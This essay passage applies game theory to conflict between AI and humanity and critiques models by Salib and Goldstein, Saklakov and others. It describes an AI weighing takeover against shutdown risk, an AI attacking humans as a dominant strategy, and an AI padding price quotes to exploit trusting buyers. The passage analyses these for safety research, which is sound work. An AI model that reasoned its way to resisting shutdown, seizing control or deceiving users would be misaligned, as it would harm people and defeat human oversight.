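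AI models don't all choose the dominant strategy. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) puts language models in safety scenarios built on classic games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister has to decide whether to accept a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons. Grok 4.1 Fast chose the dominant strategy, which was to accelerate development, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit. One scenario is weak evidence, but a model may give weight to something that the stated payoffs leave out, in which case it isn't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

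### When the payoffs are different

If peace gave each side 6000 instead of 3000, attacking would no longer be dominant. It would still be better against an attacker, but ignoring would be better against a peaceful opponent. A player who thinks the opponent will be peaceful with probability p expects 6000p from ignoring and 5000p + 1000(1 − p) from attacking, so ignoring is better if p is above one half. The answer would then depend on the choice of solution concept.

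| Solution concept | Peace pays 3000 | Peace pays 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Both attack | Both attack, both ignore, or each attacks half the time |
| Rationalizability | Both attack | Any combination |
| Level-k, above level 0 | Attack | Attack if level 0 mostly attacks, ignore if it mostly ignores |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.001 | Each attacks 77% of the time | Each attacks 50% of the time |
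| Maximin | Both attack | Both attack |

In the level-k model, a player who starts by assuming that the other side is hostile will still attack even after a thousand steps of reasoning.

If mutual attack paid −1000 each and the other payoffs stayed as in the original table, the game would be Chicken. Attacking would then be the better choice only for a player who thought the other side was at least one-third likely to back down.

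Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the conflict could be an assurance game, like the version in which peace yields 6000, or a game of Chicken. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these problems to solve. That makes it a good test for a remedy, but it isn't evidence that humans and AI will face it. They also chose payoffs that give attackers the advantage. If only a successful surprise attack yielded 5000, and a failed one led to the war that yields 1000, attack would stop being dominant once surprise attacks failed more than half the time.

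The model also applies only to moderately powerful AI. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2025) pointed out to his guest, Salib, that the dilemma disappears if one side knows it would win easily, and Salib agreed. An AI that humans can safely switch off gains nothing by attacking. An AI that could win a war with almost no losses would still find attack dominant, but it would no longer prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Showing that attack is dominant therefore doesn't show that both sides would prefer peace.

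### Commitment and repetition

In the original game, a commitment by humans never to attack doesn't help, because the AI would then get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. Humans would need to commit to ignoring the AI if it ignores them and attacking it otherwise. The AI would then get 3000 by ignoring them and 1000 by attacking.

Contracts work in a similar way for ordinary trade. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller get 3 each if both keep a bargain and 1 each if neither does. Without a contract, a player who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets 0. With a contract, the partner sues, and both end up with 2. Keeping the bargain is now strictly dominant, since a player who keeps it gets 2 instead of 1 if the other cheats, and 3 instead of 2 if the other keeps it too.

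A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. Humans might then trade an AI computing time for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth slightly more than the 5,000 a side gets by attacking alone.

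This makes peace an equilibrium, but not a dominant strategy. If trade is worth T in total, a player should keep trading only if the other side will do so with a probability above 1000 / (T − 4000).

| Number of trades | Total value to each side | Confidence in the other side needed for peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

Salib and Goldstein recognise that both peace and mutual attack are equilibria of the new game, and that doubts about the other side's rationality could still lead to war. They argue that peace is the natural choice because its payoffs are far higher. With the payoffs used here, peace first becomes an equilibrium at 1,667 trades, but their argument becomes persuasive only well above that number.

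Their calculation also leaves out discounting, which they say would in general only require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3000, so no number of trades would outweigh a successful attack.

The model also assumes that an attacker forfeits everything it earned from earlier trades. If it could keep those earnings, it would compare 5000 with the value of future trades alone. Attack would then be dominant again at any trade that both sides knew was the last, and backward induction would extend the problem to earlier trades. Salib and Goldstein accept that the game must have no fixed end.

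Another possible legal change is a right for AIs not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans can then exploit the AI or leave it alone, and the AI can obey or attack. If the AI obeys and humans exploit it, it gets 1500 and they get 3500. If it obeys and they leave it alone, both get 3000. An AI that attacks gets 1000 if humans exploit it and 5000 if they leave it alone. Exploiting the AI is the dominant strategy for humans, so an AI that expects to be exploited will obey.

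That prediction takes two steps, and the second is fragile. The AI should obey only if it is at least 80% sure that humans will exploit it. Salib and Goldstein note the odd consequence that humans would be less safe if they became kinder. The arrangement also depends on the exact payoffs. If the payoff from a lone attack were 3999 instead of 5000, the right could not work, because the AI would need at least 1000 to obey and humans would need at least 3000 to prefer exploiting it.

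### Is pre-emption dominant?

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates an AI's payoff from taking over instead of assuming a value for it. The AI receives a payoff of 1 for each period it runs, and it values each period at γ times the one before. Humans shut it down with probability p in each period. The AI can end this risk by taking over, which always succeeds but reduces its payoff by C.

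Cooperating is worth 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)) to the AI, and taking over immediately is worth γ / (1 − γ) − C, where C is the AI's loss from taking over. If γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, these come to about 50.25 and 99 − C. The AI therefore does better by taking over if C is below 48.75. An AI designed to care enough about not harming humans in effect has a much higher C, so it never takes over.

Saklakov then lets humans choose whether to trust the AI or pre-empt it by trying to shut it down. The humans' payoffs are as follows.

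| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | High | Very low |
| Humans pre-empt | Moderate | Low |

By these payoffs, pre-empting is not the humans' dominant strategy when the AI loses nothing by taking over, although Saklakov describes it as their "dominant strategy". Trust is better for the humans if the AI cooperates, so pre-empting is the best response only if they expect a fight.

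How sure the humans must be that the AI will cooperate depends on how bad the worst outcome is, which Saklakov's rankings don't specify. If the four outcomes are worth 10, 6, 3 and 0 to the humans, they should trust an AI that is more than 43% likely to cooperate. If a takeover is worth −100 instead of 0, they should trust the AI only if it is more than 96% likely to cooperate.

If fighting is strictly dominant for the AI, the humans can predict a fight from its payoffs and its rationality, without the common knowledge of incentives that Saklakov assumes. But they may be unable to know even the AI's payoffs, since Saklakov also argues that checking an advanced AI's incentives could be computationally intractable.

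Fighting may not be dominant for the AI either. If humans pre-empt, an AI that cooperates gets 0, and one that fights gets a payoff that Saklakov describes only as "low". If that is below 0, the AI does better by cooperating. The best responses then form a cycle, as in the quote game. The AI fights if humans trust it, humans pre-empt if it fights, it cooperates if they pre-empt, and they trust it if it cooperates.

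A more basic problem is that Saklakov uses the same shutdown risk even when humans trust the AI. If trusting it means never shutting it down, that risk should be 0. With γ at 0.99, cooperating is then worth 100 to the AI and taking over is worth at most 99, so peace is an equilibrium even if the AI doesn't care about humans at all. This peace would be fragile, though, because if taking over carries a penalty of 1 for the AI, a shutdown risk of just over 0.02% per period is enough to make it worthwhile.

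### Other models of the conflict

Totschnig (2025) argues in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* that researchers have neglected the possibility that an AI might attack humans because it sees them as a threat. Mossakowski and Grass (2026) write in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* that Totschnig models this as an assurance game where humans do best to surrender first if the AI is likely enough to be cooperative.

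Surrender works if peace is worth 6000 to each side, because the AI would get only 5000 by attacking. In Salib and Goldstein's original game, surrender would invite an attack. Suppose humans assign probability q to the first case and otherwise expect the AI to attack. Surrender is then worth 6000q to them and mutual attack is worth 1000, so they should surrender if q is above one sixth. But this treats losing everything as only 1000 worse than a war, which many people would dispute.

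Mossakowski and Grass object that a single choice between attack and surrender is too simple, because humans can show over time that they are willing to cooperate. They also propose replacing Nash equilibrium with other concepts, such as Berge equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for the other. Berge equilibrium leads to peace in Salib and Goldstein's game, but only by changing what the players want. Mossakowski and Grass concede that current AI development doesn't meet the conditions for it, which include each side knowing the other's goals and trusting its intentions.

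They also suggest correlated equilibrium, with signals from something like a constitution. Signals can't bring peace in the original game, because a player whose signal is "ignore" would still gain by attacking. Signals could help if the payoff from peace were 6000, since both sides would then only need a reason to expect peace.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats conflict as a failure of bargaining. In Salib and Goldstein's simple example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would win half the time, so each expects 40% from fighting. Both sides would do better under any division that gives each more than 40%.

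*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that such bargains are especially likely to fail between humans and AI, because each side may misjudge the other's strength and neither can be sure the other will keep its word as power shifts. For example, if each side thinks it would win 70% of the time, each expects 56% from war, and no division can satisfy both. War then results from inaccurate beliefs, even though attacking isn't a dominant strategy for either side.

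### What the AI earns in the quote game

The other meaning of dominance is that the stronger player comes out ahead. Whether that happens in the quote game depends heavily on the solution concept and on what each side knows.

| Concept or situation | AI's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both play safe (maximin) | 0 | 8 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 8 |
| Rationalizability | −1 to 4 | 6 to 10 |
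| Level-k, AI one step above the buyer | 4 or 0 | 6 or 8 |
| Quantal response, both with a precision of 1 | 0.46 | 7.77 |
| Quantal response, exact AI and buyer with a precision of 1 | 0 | 7.72 |
| The same, but the buyer thinks the AI quotes at random | 1.5 | 7 |
| Self-confirming or subjective equilibrium, trusting buyer | 4 | 6 |
| Buyer unaware that she can compare | 4 | 6 |
| AI commits to a mixture, or faces a no-regret learner | About 2 | About 8 |
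| Buyer commits to a mixture | 0 | About 8.4 |
| AI secretly predicts a buyer who compares 80% of the time | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Buyer can simulate the AI at a cost of 0.5 | 0 | 9 |

The AI earns most when the buyer is mistaken about it or doesn't know her options. It earns 4 from a trusting buyer, but a seller that chose its quotes by tossing a coin would earn 2. Only the other 2, which come from knowing that she will accept, are an advantage in the strict sense. Earning 4 takes little intelligence, since a program that padded every quote would do the same. Greater precision can also lower the AI's earnings, as it did against an error-prone buyer who knew how the AI behaved.

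In every row, the buyer could have guaranteed herself 8 by always comparing, if she knew she could. This guarantee is the most useful conclusion for her because it holds whatever the AI knows, predicts or commits to. It doesn't hold if the AI can change the game, for instance by making comparing so tedious that her guarantee falls to 6.

### General claims about the stronger player

Some claims hold under every concept, others hold only in two-player zero-sum games, and the rest depend on the details.

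| Claim | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| A rational player never chooses a strictly dominated strategy | Everywhere |
| A player who uses her safe strategy averages at least her security level | Everywhere |
| Secret information doesn't lower the average payoff of a player who uses it correctly | Everywhere |
| Information doesn't hurt a player even if her opponent knows she has it | Zero-sum games |
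| An equilibrium strategy protects a weaker player from any opponent | Zero-sum games |
| Publicly committing to a mixture gains a player nothing over equilibrium play | Zero-sum games |
| The player who reasons more deeply does better | Depends on judging the opponent correctly |
| The weaker player eventually notices a bad deal | Depends on feedback |
| The patient player gets its commitment value | Depends on feedback and on how patient its opponents are |
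| The stronger player comes out ahead | Depends on payoffs, feedback and commitment |

The first claim needs qualifying for quantal response models, whose players aren't fully rational and sometimes choose a dominated option, though less often than the option that dominates it. The second claim applies only if a player can find her safe strategy and carry it out, which nobody can do in chess.

Secret information can't hurt a player who uses it correctly, because she can always ignore it. If her opponent knows she has the information, he may react to it. In a zero-sum game, his reaction can't hurt her. She can still use her old safe strategy and he has no new moves, so the payoff she can guarantee doesn't fall, and her equilibrium payoff equals that guarantee. In other games, the equilibrium payoff can differ from the guaranteed one, which is why being known to simulate the other player can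 make a player worse off, as Kovařík and colleagues showed.

People who worry about highly capable AI usually have the last claim in the table in mind, but it is the least secure of the claims. It fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a brilliant prisoner and a dull one get the same sentence. Gilboa and Samet found that the repeated version can even favour the weaker player, who can use a simple automaton to extract concessions. The claim does hold for an AI that deals with trusting buyers who never learn what a fair price was.

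### Rules that make sophistication matter less

We can also design rules that make the players' sophistication matter less. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez studied such a case in 2008, after Boston changed how it assigned children to schools.

Suppose three schools, North, South and East, each have one place, and three students, Ann, Ben and Cal, all prefer them in that order. Ben has first priority at North, and Ann has priority over Cal at South. Under Boston's old rule, schools first considered only the students who had listed them first, and their decisions were final. If everyone is honest, Ben gets North, Ann gets South and Cal gets East. But if Cal lists South first, Cal gets the place there while Ann is being rejected by North, and Ann ends up at East.

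Pathak and Sönmez showed that, in effect, families who didn't strategise lost their priority to those who did. Boston replaced its rule with deferred acceptance, under which schools fill places only provisionally. After North rejects Ann, she can still apply to South and displace Cal. No family can gain by ranking schools dishonestly, so honesty is a weakly dominant strategy, and economists call the rule strategy-proof.

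A similar change would work in the quote game. Suppose a regulator audits 10% of quotes at random and fines the AI 50 for padding. Padding then costs an average of 5 in fines, so the AI gets −1 if the buyer accepts and −6 if she compares. It still gets 0 from a fair quote, which is now strictly dominant. A buyer who understands this can accept and get 10, however capable the AI is. The rule fails if the AI can work out which quotes the regulator will audit, because it can then pad only the others, an option that the table leaves out.

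Strategy-proof rules protect people only if they recognise the dominant strategy, and people often don't. In the two-player guessing game, where 0 is the dominant strategy, most of the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's study never chose it.

Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017. A strategy is *obviously* dominant if, at every point where a player might depart from it, the worst outcome from keeping to it is at least as good as the best outcome from departing. She can then see that the strategy is best without working through everything the other players might do.

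Suppose a painting is worth 10 to a bidder in a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding 10 is weakly dominant. A higher bid changes the result only if someone else has bid more than 10, and then the bidder overpays. But bidding 10 isn't obviously dominant in Li's sense, because its worst result, winning nothing, is worse than the best result of bidding 12, which is getting the painting almost free.

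If the price rises until only one bidder remains, staying in until it reaches 10 is obviously dominant for a bidder who values the item at 10. At a price of 8, quitting gives her nothing, and staying a little longer can't leave her worse off. Once the price reaches 10, she can't gain by staying. In Li's experiments, people played the dominant strategy more often when it was obvious.

In later experiments, obvious dominance didn't always help. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) compares ways of rationing something when people want different amounts. Under the rule it studies, everyone gets what they ask for up to a common limit. If three people want 2, 5 and 8 hours of a mechanic's time and only 12 hours are available, the limit is 5 and they get 2, 5 and 5. Nobody can gain by lying about how much they want.

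An obviously strategy-proof version of this rule did not improve people's performance. A version that gave them feedback while they could still change their requests improved it greatly. A version in which people reported in turn helped modestly, even though it had no dominant strategies. Seeing the effect of a choice may therefore help people more than a theoretical guarantee that they needn't think about what others will do.

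*Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020) suggests why obvious dominance sometimes fails. In its experiment with an obviously strategy-proof way of trading places, 93% of people played truthfully when they only had to take something already available. When the obviously dominant strategy required them to pass and wait for something better, they were no more truthful than under the ordinary version of the rule. Passing requires thinking ahead, one of the abilities the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.
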